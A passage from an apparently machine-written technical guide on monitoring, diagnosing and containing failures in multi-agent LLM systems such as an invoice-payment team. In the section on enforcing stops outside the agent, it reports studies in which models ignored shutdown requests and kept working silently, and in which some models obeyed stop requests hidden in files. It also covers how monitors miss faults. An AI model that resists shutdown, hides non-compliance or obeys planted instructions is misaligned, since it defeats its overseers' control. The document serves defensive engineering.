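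Comparison did not help detect altered outputs or the bypassed guardrail. The log of a bypassed guardrail contains a normal "pass", and only someone who understands the request and knows the policy can see that it should have been a refusal. The 09:00 mistake belongs in this group because the records agent wrote a well-formed account number to the right place in the normal time. Dubey considers a wrong but plausible value impossible to detect from such data without an outside reference, like the clerk's telephone call.

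Other tests of judges give mixed results. Dubey found that a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 54.8% of failures and flagged 5.2% of healthy runs. It caught all 21 cases in which an agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted content, all of which Dubey's statistical monitor caught. In the tests of *LumiMAS*, a judge based on GPT-4o correctly classified 79.7% of runs with and without poisoned memory, compared with 47.7% for the combined detector. But the same judge flagged 87.2% of the normal runs in the test with hostile web pages. Newer models may do better than these, so the company should measure its judge on its own past cases before relying on it.

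Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read that text. *LumiMAS* lists earlier systems that inspect an agent's reasoning and planned tool calls and block unsafe steps. This can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. But the text doesn't fully explain how the model reaches a decision, and agents sometimes act against it, as the MAST labelling showed. Dubey concedes that measurements inside the model are better than any outside log, but a company that rents its model usually has no access to them. As of late 2026, the written reasoning is a useful extra source of alarms. A worrying passage is worth investigating, but the agent's actions still need to be checked when its reasoning looks harmless.

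### Warn before the run fails

An alarm is most useful before the payment goes out, so early-warning monitors estimate after each step how likely the run is to fail. PrefixGuard learns to do this from past runs for which only the final outcome is known. A language model works out once how to turn the log into fixed fields. After that, a small neural network keeps a running summary of the steps and updates the risk after each one, without calling the language model again.

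The user chooses how far ahead the monitor looks. The table gives results for customer-service tasks (τ²-Bench) and web browsing (WebArena). The lead is the share of the run remaining when the alarm sounds, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero.

| Test | Looks ahead | Failures caught | Average lead | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 3 steps | 99.7% | 16.5% | 12.3% |
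| τ²-Bench | To the end | 87.8% | 55.3% | 10.8% |
| WebArena | 3 steps | 51.4% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| WebArena | To the end | 65.7% | 40.1% | 9.1% |

How early an alarm comes matters as much as how many failures it catches. An older statistical method caught every failure on three of the four benchmarks in the study, but its average warning came only 4–8% of the run's length before the failure, which often leaves no time to intervene.

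Huang, Hu and colleagues tested the monitor only on tasks and agents that also appeared in the training runs, so it may partly have learned which tasks usually fail. This limitation matters less to the invoice team, which does the same job every day, than to a team that gets a different project each week.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, take the opposite approach and train a language model to monitor runs. At each step, the 7-billion-parameter model reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm, naming the step and the agent at fault. To teach it when to raise an alarm, the researchers showed it pairs of records, one ending just before the decisive error and the other just after. The decisive error is the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. Some of these errors occurred naturally, and the researchers inserted others into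 successful runs.

In their test, the model flagged 2.4% of safe runs and identified the exact step of the error in 59.5% of failed ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, without special training, was almost as good at finding the step (54.0%) but flagged 43.2% of safe runs. But the safe runs were unusually clean, because the researchers had removed any with an invalid tool call or a turn that strayed from the goal. Ordinary successful runs contain small mistakes that agents later correct, which would probably set off more false alarms.

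The model's lead on outside data is also less certain than it looks. On Who&When, a collection of failed runs, the paper reports 57.69% accuracy at finding the right step for the trained model and 38.10% for GPT-4.1. These percentages must come from different numbers of runs, since the first fits 15 of 26 and the second 16 of 42. The paper may have scored each model only on the runs where it raised an alarm. If so, the two models found about the same number of errors, and the trained model scored higher because it raised fewer wrong alarms.

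Dubey's low-compute statistical monitor did not do this job on the *AgentForesight* data. It caught 4.8% of the failures at a setting meant to flag 5% of healthy runs. In 61% of the failed runs, at most three steps remained after the error, too few for small surprises to add up.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose 1% of the day's 400 invoices are faulty, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the correct ones. On an average day it raises 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 true alarms and 396 × 0.05 = 19.8 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are real. If a clerk needs ten minutes to check each alarm, the false ones take 3.3 hours a day. A clerk who keeps finding nothing may stop looking carefully, and a warning doesn't protect the system if people miss it, as OpenAI found in 2026.

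Benchmarks make monitors look better than this because they contain far more faults than ordinary work does. Half the test runs for *LumiMAS* were faulty, and about three in four alarms were real. At the same average detection and false-alarm rates, the company's invoices would produce 3.1 true alarms and 106 false ones a day, so about 3% would be real.

Adding monitors can increase false alarms. If each of the five agents had its own monitor, each monitor flagged 5% of correct invoices, and their mistakes were independent, together they would flag 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, of correct invoices, which is about 90 false alarms a day. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each monitor could flag only about 1%.

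A second stage that looks again at each alarm helps, because it works on a group in which faults are much more common. The calculation is easiest with odds, the number of faulty invoices for each correct one:

odds after a check = odds before × (share of faulty flagged ÷ share of correct flagged).

The odds of a real failure start at 4 to 396. An alarm from the monitor multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, to about 1 to 5.5. If a judge with the rates that Dubey measured confirms the alarm, the odds are multiplied by 0.548 ÷ 0.052, or about 10.5, to about 1.9 to 1. The table compares this with the second stage of *LumiMAS*, a language model that sorts alarms by type and can dismiss them as harmless. That stage cut false alarms by about 60% on average, and the calculation optimistically assumes that it dismisses no true alarms.

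| Arrangement | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share real | Faulty invoices missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 3.6 | 19.8 | 15% | 0.4 |
| Monitor, then a filter that removes 60% of false alarms | 3.6 | 7.9 | 31% | 0.4 |
| Monitor, then a judge with Dubey's rates | 2.0 | 1.0 | 66% | 2.0 |

The judge cuts the clerk's work from almost four hours to half an hour but lets through 1.6 more faulty invoices a day. This still saves time if each misdirected payment takes an hour to recover, but it isn't worth it if some of the money is lost to a forger for good. For payments, then, the judge should decide which alarms the clerk checks first, and the other flagged payments should stay on hold until someone has cleared them.

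The figures also assume that the judge's mistakes are independent of the monitor's. In Dubey's tests, the judge missed most of the corrupted content that the monitor caught, so it would have dismissed many of those alarms. Alarms about content should go to a program or person that can check the content against an outside source.

The company can also group alarms by the record they share. The affected supplier sends five invoices an hour. If all five are correct and false alarms are independent, the monitor flags three or more in about 0.1% of hours. If their shared record is wrong and the monitor can detect this, for example because the account appears on no earlier bank statement, it flags three or more 99% of the time. The first three invoices came at 09:12, 09:24 and 09:36, so a group alarm could have sounded at 09:36, at least twelve minutes before the first wrong payment. A real change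 of bank would set off the same alarm, so the company should hold the supplier's payments and telephone the supplier.

### Try a flagged run again

Some alarms need no person, because the agent can correct its own mistake. Dubey took 55 runs that had ended in a wrong answer and resumed each from the last step in which the agent had gathered facts. He repeated this three times with each of several kinds of help.

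| What the agent received | Runs that then succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only a new attempt | 16% |
| An instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The name of the check that had failed | 45% |
| The failed check and the values it had found | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Naming the failed check was the only hint that worked clearly better than a plain retry after Dubey corrected for multiple comparisons. Giving the agent the values added nothing, although 26 of the 55 detailed hints contained the correct total. Across all 120 runs, retrying with the name of the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and used about one extra model call per run. The checks had not flagged any correct runs, so retrying did not spoil any of them.

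Retrying works less well when the cause lies outside the agent. In a small test of 25 runs, retrying fixed four of five cases where the agent had drifted from its goal. When a tool was broken, the agent fetched the same broken result again, so the software ended the run early and passed the problem on.

These agents worked on practice tasks, where starting again did no harm. The invoice team can safely retry an invoice that is still in the queue if the records agent goes back to the supplier's letter rather than just rereading its own entry. After the money has been transferred, a retry could pay the supplier twice.

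## Find the agent and the step where the fault began

Before the company repairs anything, it needs to know where the fault began. Suppose the alarm at 11:00 is a phone call from the supplier. Its 09:12 invoice was due this morning, and no money has arrived, although the company's 10:00 report lists the invoice as paid. Neither the payment agent, which sent the money, nor the report writer, which called the invoice settled, caused the failure, although the company would suspect one of them first.

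### Follow the error backward

An investigator can start at the symptom and work back through the log one handoff at a time, comparing what each agent received with what it passed on. If the two match, the agent only passed the error on, and the investigator next checks whatever supplied its input. If they differ, the agent introduced the error.

| Agent and time | What it received | What it passed on | Result |
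|---|---|---|---|
| Report writer, 10:00 | Payment log: invoice settled | Report: invoice settled | Passed the error on |
| Payment agent, 09:48 to 10:00 | Supplier record: account B | Transfer to account B | Passed the error on |
| Records agent, 09:00 | Supplier's letter: account A | Supplier record: account B | Introduced the error |

If account B appears in the letter itself, the records agent copied it correctly, and the search continues outside the company with whoever sent the letter.

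*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) automated this comparison. In one example, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. A list of which steps depended on which would show that the wrong answer depended on the program, but not that the program was right. Giving the diagnosing model only such a list produced mixed results. Adding the comparisons raised its accuracy at finding the faulty step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of runs tested. Diagnosing 1,228 runs cost about $1.90.

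### The earliest wrong state and the decisive step

"Where the fault began" can mean either the earliest wrong state or the decisive step, whose correction would have saved the run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step formally. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ^(i,t) be the run that results when somebody replaces agent i's action at step t with a correct one, leaves the earlier steps alone and lets the later ones adjust. The error is decisive if

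Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0.

If several errors pass this test, the earliest counts.

Suppose the planner notes at 08:50 that a clerk has confirmed the supplier's letter, although nobody has. At 09:00 the records agent reads the note and stores the number. The note is the first error. But if the records agent would have stored the number anyway, correcting the note would not have prevented that, and the decisive step is storing the number at 09:00. The company should still correct the note, because another agent may rely on it.

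A fault often begins before the step labelled as decisive. In the 37 runs where Wang and colleagues placed the origin earlier, the median gap was three steps. Usually a plan or list of facts already contained the false assumption.

Some failures have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined 596 failed runs of customer-service agents for the first database change that made the correct final state unreachable. Only 66 runs (11.1%) had one. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have finished. With other agents and tasks, the share of failed runs with such a change ranged from 0% to 87%. By this stricter test, the invoice team's decisive step is the first wrong transfer, since a clerk could still have corrected the record before then.

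Runs can also contain several errors, and experts may disagree about which one mattered. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore keeps several experts' views of each failure instead of a single answer.

### Who&When and the first methods

Most research on failure attribution uses Who&When, a benchmark by Zhang, Yin and colleagues. It contains 184 failed runs, 126 from teams that CaptainAgent generated automatically and 58 from the hand-crafted system Magentic-One. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. This took 84 hours of work, or about 27 minutes a run, and the experts were unsure of 15–30% of their first labels.

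Zhang, Yin and colleagues compared three basic methods in their own tests. The best method for finding the agent at fault was right in 53.5% of runs, and the best for finding the step where the fault began was right in 14.2%. Both figures are averages over tests where the methods were given the correct answer to the task and tests where they weren't. The table shows what the methods cost on the hand-crafted runs with GPT-4o.

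| Method | Tokens per run | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log | 17,106 | 57.0% | 4.4% |
| Search by halves | 34,659 | 44.0% | 6.9% |
| Read step by step and stop at the first mistake | 87,720 | 36.0% | 7.9% |
| Read the whole log, then check the named agent's steps | 149,177 | 57.0% | 12.3% |

A model that reads the whole log at once can compare the agents, but it easily misses a single step in a long text. Binary search takes only about six queries for a 50-step run, because the model repeatedly picks the half that it judges to contain the mistake. But one wrong pick permanently excludes the correct step. A model that reads step by step can stop too early, at a mistake that the agents later correct.

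The scores for identifying the step where the fault began are poor even for their time. Naagarajan and Streif calculated that always naming the last step would be right in 12% of the hand-crafted runs.

Newer models alone have not solved the problem. In *CoEvo-RSI*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the whole log to five models from 2026, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. On the hand-crafted runs, the models identified the agent at fault in 47–60% of cases and the step where the fault began in 3–12%. None of the five came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose models may do better.

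### Replay a run or compare many

To test a suspected step by replay, the investigator restores the state just before it, changes one thing and lets the same agents continue. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that any claim about what caused a failure should rest on such an experiment. Many methods only ask a model to predict the result. Others regenerate the whole run, so the steps before the suspected one can change too.

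The investigator should also replay the step unchanged, because an agent may succeed by luck the second time. In Dubey's tests of retries, 16% of the failed runs succeeded on a simple retry. Testing every step of a 50-step run five times with a change and five times without takes 500 partial runs. *Dittany* (2026) describes DoVer, a method that replays runs to test particular suspicions. Replay needs saved states and safe substitutes for outside services. The invoice team would need a simulated bank, so that a replay sends no money.

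Spectrum analysis, which comes from software testing, compares what happened in successful and failed runs. At 50 payments an hour, the payment agent sent about 60 payments between 09:48 and 11:00, and six went to the wrong account. The agent's involvement can't explain why only those six went wrong, because it sent all of them. Only the six wrong payments used the supplier's 09:00 record, so that record is the most likely source of the error. The comparison does not show whether the records agent misread the letter or somebody forged it.

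FAMAS, a version of this method for agents, has to run the same task repeatedly to get runs to compare. It also needs the correct answer to each task, so Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) left FAMAS out of their tests in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. A company that processes hundreds of similar invoices a day already has runs to compare, but it has to know which ones failed.

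### Causal graphs and trained tracers

Liao and colleagues turn the log into a graph in which an arrow shows that one step used information from another. Their system finds the step where the failure became visible and traces the arrows backward. A language model then works forward through those steps and marks where an error entered, spread, changed or disappeared. The system looks separately for loops, because agents that repeat themselves may fail without passing on any false information. It keeps at most four candidates and asks the model which correction would have prevented the failure, but it doesn't rerun the task to test the answer.

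Accuracy at finding the step fell from 32.8% to 1.7% on the hand-crafted runs without the search along the arrows, and from 50.0% to 33.3% on the generated runs without the search for loops. The method needs no training, but it makes more model calls than a single reading of the log. It can also miss a cause that fits neither pattern.

The developers of a trained tracer do the expensive work before it diagnoses any new failures. AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model, was trained on failures whose causes its developers had established by replay. Su and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on logs with known errors, while another agent improved the harness around it. Their model diagnosed all 184 Who&When runs for $0.16, compared with $3.55 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. To train such a tracer on its own agents' runs, a company first needs many failures whose causes are reliably labeled.

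The table compares results on Who&When from runs in which the method was not given the correct answer to the task. CHIEF is an earlier method that builds causal graphs.

| Method | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Generated: agent | Generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores among the three basic methods of Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 53.4% | 8.8% | 51.1% | 16.6% |
| AgenTracer | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
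| Trained model of Su and colleagues | 68.4% | 29.3% | 62.2% | 44.7% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| Handoff comparison of Guo and colleagues | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Causal graph of Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Step accuracy has risen a great deal since those first tests, but on the hand-crafted runs even the best of these methods gets the step wrong about two-thirds of the time. The ranking also depends on the underlying model. CHIEF's step accuracy on the hand-crafted runs drops from 29.3% to 17.0% when it uses MiniMax 2.5. With the model that Guo and colleagues used, a plain binary search also found 31.0% of the faulty steps in those runs, so comparing handoffs did not improve accuracy there.

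Much higher scores usually come from artificial failures. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, according to *ReCast* (2026). Its developers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so they know where each error is. In *RecordRoute* (2026), Duan, Li and colleagues trained a simple program to rank steps by their words and word fragments. It found the exact step in 90.9% of the artificial failures they tested, but in only 27.1% of natural failures from another benchmark, TraceElephant. *ASCon* (2026) reports 63.9% for another small tracer on its main test, but Duan and colleagues measured 18.8% for that tracer on the same natural failures.

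Artificial failures can also contain clues that reveal the faulty step. In the Magentic-One part of Who&When Pro, the orchestrator's log still held the original instructions. In 636 of 811 runs, the inserted error was the only step that did not match them. A tracer could use this mismatch to score well without diagnosing anything. Guo and colleagues removed the clue before testing.

### The crashes behind the hand-crafted scores

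In November 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a flaw in Who&When caused by the content-filter crashes described earlier. The crashes ended 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs, and in 25 of those the harness supplied the final answer. The experts who labelled the runs still had to name an agent as the one at fault. They named the orchestrator in four of the 25 and another agent, mostly the web-browsing agent, in the other 21.

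Those labels may still be partly right, because the run might have finished before the filter stopped it if the browsing agent had not gone wrong. Nobody has replayed the runs to check. A tracer is therefore marked wrong for correctly reporting the crash, and often marked right for naming the browsing agent.

The effect on published scores could be large. Liao and colleagues report 32.8% accuracy in finding the step, which is 19 of 58 runs. Depending on how many of those 19 are among the 25 doubtful runs, their method's accuracy on the other 33 could be anywhere from 0% to 58%. The method named the correct agent in 43 of the 58 runs, so its agent accuracy on the same 33 could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. It beats CHIEF at finding steps by only two runs. Until somebody rescores the methods without the doubtful runs, the ranking on the hand-crafted set is weak evidence of which method is better.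 The generated runs contain no such crashes, but they have at most ten steps each, so they are a poor test of how the methods handle long logs.

A tracer that can only name agents will also miss faults in tools and guardrails. When Zhang, Li and colleagues injected such faults, the best models located the faulty component in 31% of cases and identified both the location and the type of fault in 22%. The company should therefore include "harness", "tool" and "unknown" among its tracer's possible outputs.

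### Contain first when the damage continues

At 11:00, four more invoices with the wrong account number are waiting for payment. If a person needs 27 minutes to diagnose the fault, as the Who&When experts did on average, two or three of those payments will go out first. The company should hold all four immediately. It can do so before diagnosing the fault because the supplier's call identifies the affected account and the provenance record shows which invoices use it. If the company paused only the agent that a tracer blamed, it would pause the wrong one about a quarter of the time, even with the best-scoring tracer in the table.

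Diagnosis can come before containment if the run is over, if its effects have stayed inside the system, or if stopping the run would do more harm than the fault. For example, correcting a mistake in a finished internal report can wait. Whichever comes first, the company should save the logs before it changes anything.

The repair does depend on the diagnosis. Suppose the supplier's letter was forged:

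| What the company concludes | Repair | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The payment agent made a mistake | Replace the payment agent | The new agent pays into the same account |
| The records agent misread the letter | Use a model that reads more accurately | The new model copies the next forged number perfectly |
| Nobody confirmed the letter | Have a clerk telephone the supplier | The clerk can catch the next forgery |

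*CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, replays a failure, where possible, changing the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. If this does not isolate one cause, the system records several causes or "unknown". Without these checks, developers might train a model to work around a broken tool instead of fixing it.

Totals over many failures can be more reliable than single diagnoses. In the 2025 tests on hand-crafted runs, all three basic methods identified the agent that the experts had blamed most often. But this agent, the browsing agent, also received most of the blame for the crashes, so the result needs checking.

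For a single incident, a tracer is most useful for showing a person where to start reading. In 2025, the model that read the whole log picked a step within five of the labelled step in 43.1% of the hand-crafted runs. A person can check the picked step and the five on either side much faster than a log of 100 steps, and should go further back if the earliest of those eleven already contains the error.

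## Stop the damage without stopping everything

Holding the four queued payments at 11:00 solves only part of the problem, because the wrong account number is still in the supplier records. By noon the affected supplier will send five more invoices, and the other suppliers will send 45. The table compares what the company could stop at 11:00.

| What the company stops | Wrong payments that still go out | Healthy invoices delayed |
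|---|---|---|
| Only the records agent | 9 | 0 |
| Only the four queued payments | 5 | 0 |
| All five agents, for an hour | 0 | 45, plus those already in the queue |
| Every payment that uses the 09:00 record | 0 | 0 |

The nine wrong payments are the four in the queue and the five for invoices that arrive by noon. Pausing the records agent doesn't prevent them, because the payment agent reads the number from the shared memory. Five of the nine would go out by noon and the other four by 12:48. The last two options hold the nine back only until the company lifts the stop, so the company must correct the record and the held invoices before lifting it.

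The hold in the last row also covers payments that no agent has requested yet. When a late alarm sounded in Zhan and colleagues' workflow tests of their containment system, AIRLOCK, the agents had requested only one of the 76 harmful actions that a stop could still prevent. Cancelling only the queued requests would have missed the other 75.

Processing the 45 healthy invoices also requires a correct cash forecast. The company has held back the 11:00 forecast, and somebody must add the six unpaid debts to it before the planner uses it.

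### Stops from narrow to wide

The company can choose among six kinds of stop:

| Stop | In the invoice team | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one action | Hold one queued transfer | Other transfers with the same wrong number | One late payment |
| Revoke one permission | Bar payments to this supplier | False data that goes elsewhere, such as into the cash forecast | Every payment to this supplier waits |
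| Pause one agent | Pause the records agent | Whatever other agents have already read | New suppliers and changes of account wait |
| Quarantine all tainted work | Hold everything derived from the 09:00 record | Anything missing from the provenance record | Some correct work waits too |
| Trip a circuit breaker between groups | Block everything that passes from the agents that read documents to the agent that pays | Faulty data that crossed earlier, and faults within a group | All new payments wait |
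| Shut everything down | Stop all five agents | Transfers that the bank has already accepted | All work stops |

A circuit breaker is software that cuts a connection when a measurement passes a threshold. It can act before anyone knows which agent is at fault.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends a similar scale, which runs from throttling (slowing a system down) and pausing through isolation to termination. If the company cut all payments to a fifth of their usual rate, one wrong payment an hour would go out instead of five, but 36 of the 45 correct ones would wait. Throttling is a reasonable first step when nobody knows which work is affected. Once the company can trace the bad record, a hold on that record stops more wrong payments and delays fewer correct ones.

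Even a full shutdown takes planning. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to bring a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) objects that such rules rarely specify who may stop a system or what counts as a safe state. He contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop by pressing a button, with a process plant, which has to shut down in sequence. The invoice team is more like the plant, so the company should first block new transfers, then wait until the bank has confirmed or rejected each transfer already sent, and turn off the log last.

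Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI. They found that nobody stopped the AI in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Where someone could have stopped it but didn't, the missing means were mostly technical for agentic systems and mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms. A shutdown can also fail because new agents start with the same access, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

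### Enforce the stop outside the agent

None of these stops should depend on the agent's cooperation. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into recorded tasks and tested seven current models 63,000 times. Although the models could check whether a request came from their operator, they failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 1.4% on recorded sessions with developers and 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. On both sets of tasks, most models that failed to comply kept working without saying that they refused, so a monitor that looks only for refusals would miss them.

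When the models had no way to check requests, Qwen's rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5%, and Claude Fable 5's rose from zero to 23.0%. Some models also obeyed people they should have ignored. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs in which a file or query result contained a hidden stop request. Anyone who could send the invoice team a document might be able to halt such an agent.

The harness should therefore enforce the stop, but common harness software can fail to do so. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five can pause for human approval before an action, but in all five the pause stopped only the branch that had asked for approval. Other actions in the same step went ahead. Suppose the planner asks a clerk to approve a change of account and, in the same step, sends a payment to the new account. The payment goes out while the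 clerk is deciding, so rejecting the change doesn't stop it.

In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one of these frameworks, LangGraph, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request went ahead during the pause, while none of the 694 later actions did. Khan then ran four language models on three tasks known to provoke the problem, and an action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This never happened when each action had to pass through a separate program that checked for a pending decision. On an independent customer-service benchmark, the models mostly made changes one at a time, so the problem is probably much rarer in everyday work, but it is still a poor idea to rely on that pattern for payments.

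Cancelling a run has a similar weakness. In every framework where Khan could test it, a tool running on a separate thread finished its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list what other common signs of a stop leave open:

| Sign that something has stopped | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| The service acknowledges the cancellation | The underlying work, or tasks it handed on, can still finish |
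| The agent's process ends | Queued messages and scheduled jobs can still run elsewhere |
| The agent's credential no longer works | Other credentials derived from it, and operations a service has already accepted, may still work |

If the payment agent has scheduled a transfer for the afternoon, for example, the bank may carry it out even after the company revokes the agent's login. Zhu and Wang propose placing a barrier wherever an action takes effect, which here is the bank's payment interface. In their small test suite, which used no real outside services, a late action got through in two runs that relied only on cancellation and in one that only stopped issuing new authority. The barrier blocked the late action in both runs that used it. Zhu and Wang report "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, so a lack of response from a disconnected service does not count as a successful stop.

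### How AIRLOCK finds the tainted work

AIRLOCK enforces stops from outside the agents and tries to stop only the work that the fault has reached. Each machine, or site, has a supervising program that checks agents' requests and keeps an ordered log of their messages, reads and writes of shared data, and external actions. A central coordinator combines these logs into a provenance record.

The record is a graph, like the company's map, but its arrows show what actually happened. Some arrows run from a piece of data to the task that read it, and others link successive tasks that share a conversation or memory. A third kind runs from a task to the tasks it delegated, but taint does not spread along these. Each version of a file has its own fingerprint, so the system can tell the 08:59 supplier record from the 09:00 one. Unless a task declares which inputs it used, AIRLOCK assumes it used everything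 it received.

An alarm names one or more starting points, X₀. The taint then spreads by this rule:

taint(v) ⟺ v ∈ X₀, or v used some u for which taint(u) holds and t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u → v).

Here t_taint(u) is the time u became tainted, and t_use(u → v) is the time v used u. The times matter because an agent may have read data before the fault affected it. A payment that relied on the 08:59 record is clean, even though it went to the same supplier through the same agents. The 09:12 invoice is tainted because its account lookup came after the fault.

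Links through shared memory can make the tainted area much larger. If the payment agent handles the whole day's invoices in one long conversation, the rule marks every payment it makes after it reads the wrong record at 09:12, including the 45 an hour to other suppliers. Starting a fresh conversation for each invoice would limit the marked payments along this path to those for the affected supplier.

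The cash forecast causes a similar problem. The planner used the 10:00 forecast, which omitted one debt, to schedule other suppliers' invoices. If those invoices wait as long as the affected supplier's do, about 30 of them are still unpaid at 11:00, and AIRLOCK's rule would mark them all. The likely harm is only that a genuine supplier is paid early, so a clerk could reasonably clear them. AIRLOCK doesn't yet let a person clear such work, although Zhan and colleagues suggest adding a step for this. The system tracks what an agent has seen but not whether that information made a difference, so in a trial with three coding agents, three pieces of outdated text led it to mark 11 of 22 entries on a shared board.

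### Quarantine, or cut the fewest connections

AIRLOCK can contain tainted work in two ways. The default, full quarantine, pauses every tainted task, withdraws its permission to act on the outside world, and holds all tainted files and pending actions. Full quarantine needs no further calculation once the trace is complete.

The other way leaves some tainted agents running but blocks every route from them to a protected effect, meaning an external effect that the company has said tainted work must never cause. AIRLOCK draws a second graph of the work now in progress, including the next action that each task could take. It then looks for the cheapest set of switches C:

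minimise Σ c(a) over all a in C, such that no path leads from tainted work to a protected effect.

Operators can contain a failure by pausing tasks or revoking individual permissions. Each of these actions blocks some of the routes by which the failure can spread, but it also stops some healthy work. The goal is to find the set of actions that blocks every route to the parts of the system that need protection, with the least estimated loss of healthy work. In network theory, this set is called a minimum cut.

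In a simplified version of the invoice team, suppose each option's penalty is the number of healthy invoices it would delay in the next hour, plus 0.01 for each switch. Pausing the payment agent has a penalty of 45.01. Revoking its permission to pay the affected supplier has a penalty of 0.01 and blocks all nine payments. Holding the four queued transfers one by one has a penalty of 0.04 but doesn't block the next five, so it isn't a complete cut. AIRLOCK would choose the revocation. A person could see this without a calculation, but in a large system the tainted work may have many routes to the outside.

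A switch is useful only if it works in time. AIRLOCK counts switch a as blocking arrow e only if

t_now + β + L < d(e),

where β is the time allowed for planning (50 milliseconds in the tests), L is the longest time the command is expected to take (usually 400 milliseconds), and d(e) is the earliest moment the action could happen. A switch therefore doesn't count against a transfer due in 300 milliseconds, and AIRLOCK has to find one that does or report that it cannot contain the fault in time. When Zhan and colleagues added a four-second delay to the commands, a version that ignored deadlines let a harmful action through in one of 12 runs. The normal version let none through, but a difference of one run is weak evidence.

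Finding the least disruptive cut can be very slow, because one switch may block arrows in several places. AIRLOCK usually avoids this because the switches at each agent are nested, so pausing a task also blocks everything that revoking its permission would block. A standard network-flow calculation then finds the best cut. Building the graph and solving it took about a tenth of a second.

### Fence first, then release

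The agents keep working while AIRLOCK sends its commands, and logs from different sites don't arrive in a common order. A tainted message could leave one machine just before the coordinator concludes that it has found all the tainted work. AIRLOCK therefore starts with stricter holds than it may need and releases some of them later:

1. It sends the first cut to every site involved and labels the tainted tasks, so that each site holds any new actions they request. If time is short, it also applies a wider temporary hold around everything tainted.
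2. Each site applies the command under the same software lock that every external action must pass through, so each action falls either clearly before the command or clearly after it. The site then reports how far its log had reached at that moment.
3. The coordinator reads every log up to the reported point and updates the trace. It declares the fault contained only when all sites have confirmed their holds and no route remains from tainted work to a protected effect.
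4. It recalculates the cheapest cut from the full information and releases the temporary holds that the new cut doesn't need.

Zhan and colleagues prove that, under the system's assumptions, no tainted work can cause a protected effect after step 3. A harmful action may still get through between the alarm and the end of step 3, a median of 0.18 seconds in the main tests. The labels in step 1 are essential. When some were left out, harmful actions got through in 31 of 400 runs of a simplified model. If a site's log is missing, AIRLOCK reports the result as indeterminate and keeps every hold.

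A company without AIRLOCK can follow the same sequence by hand. The invoice company could hold all payments for five minutes, find everything that used the 09:00 record, and then release the rest. At 50 payments an hour, the hold would delay about four payments.

### How AIRLOCK compared with ordinary controls

Zhan and colleagues compared AIRLOCK with the stops built into two widely used products, A2A (Google's protocol for messages between agents) and LangGraph. They ran workflows of seven agents on three sites, inserted faulty content and then gave every system the same correct alarm. A run counts as clean if no tainted work caused a protected effect after the alarm. "Work kept" is the share of healthy work at risk that finished without being redone.

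| Control | Clean runs | Work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: block the faulty agent's output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to a checkpoint and run again | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| AIRLOCK: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| AIRLOCK: minimum cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

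Cancelling the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output, which is also why pausing the records agent at 11:00 fails. LangGraph's rollback eventually let nearly all the healthy work finish, but it reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 external actions.

LangGraph ran on fewer workflows than A2A, so its 18 runs are not exactly comparable with A2A's 42. Even with no leaks in 42 runs, the true leak rate could be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence.

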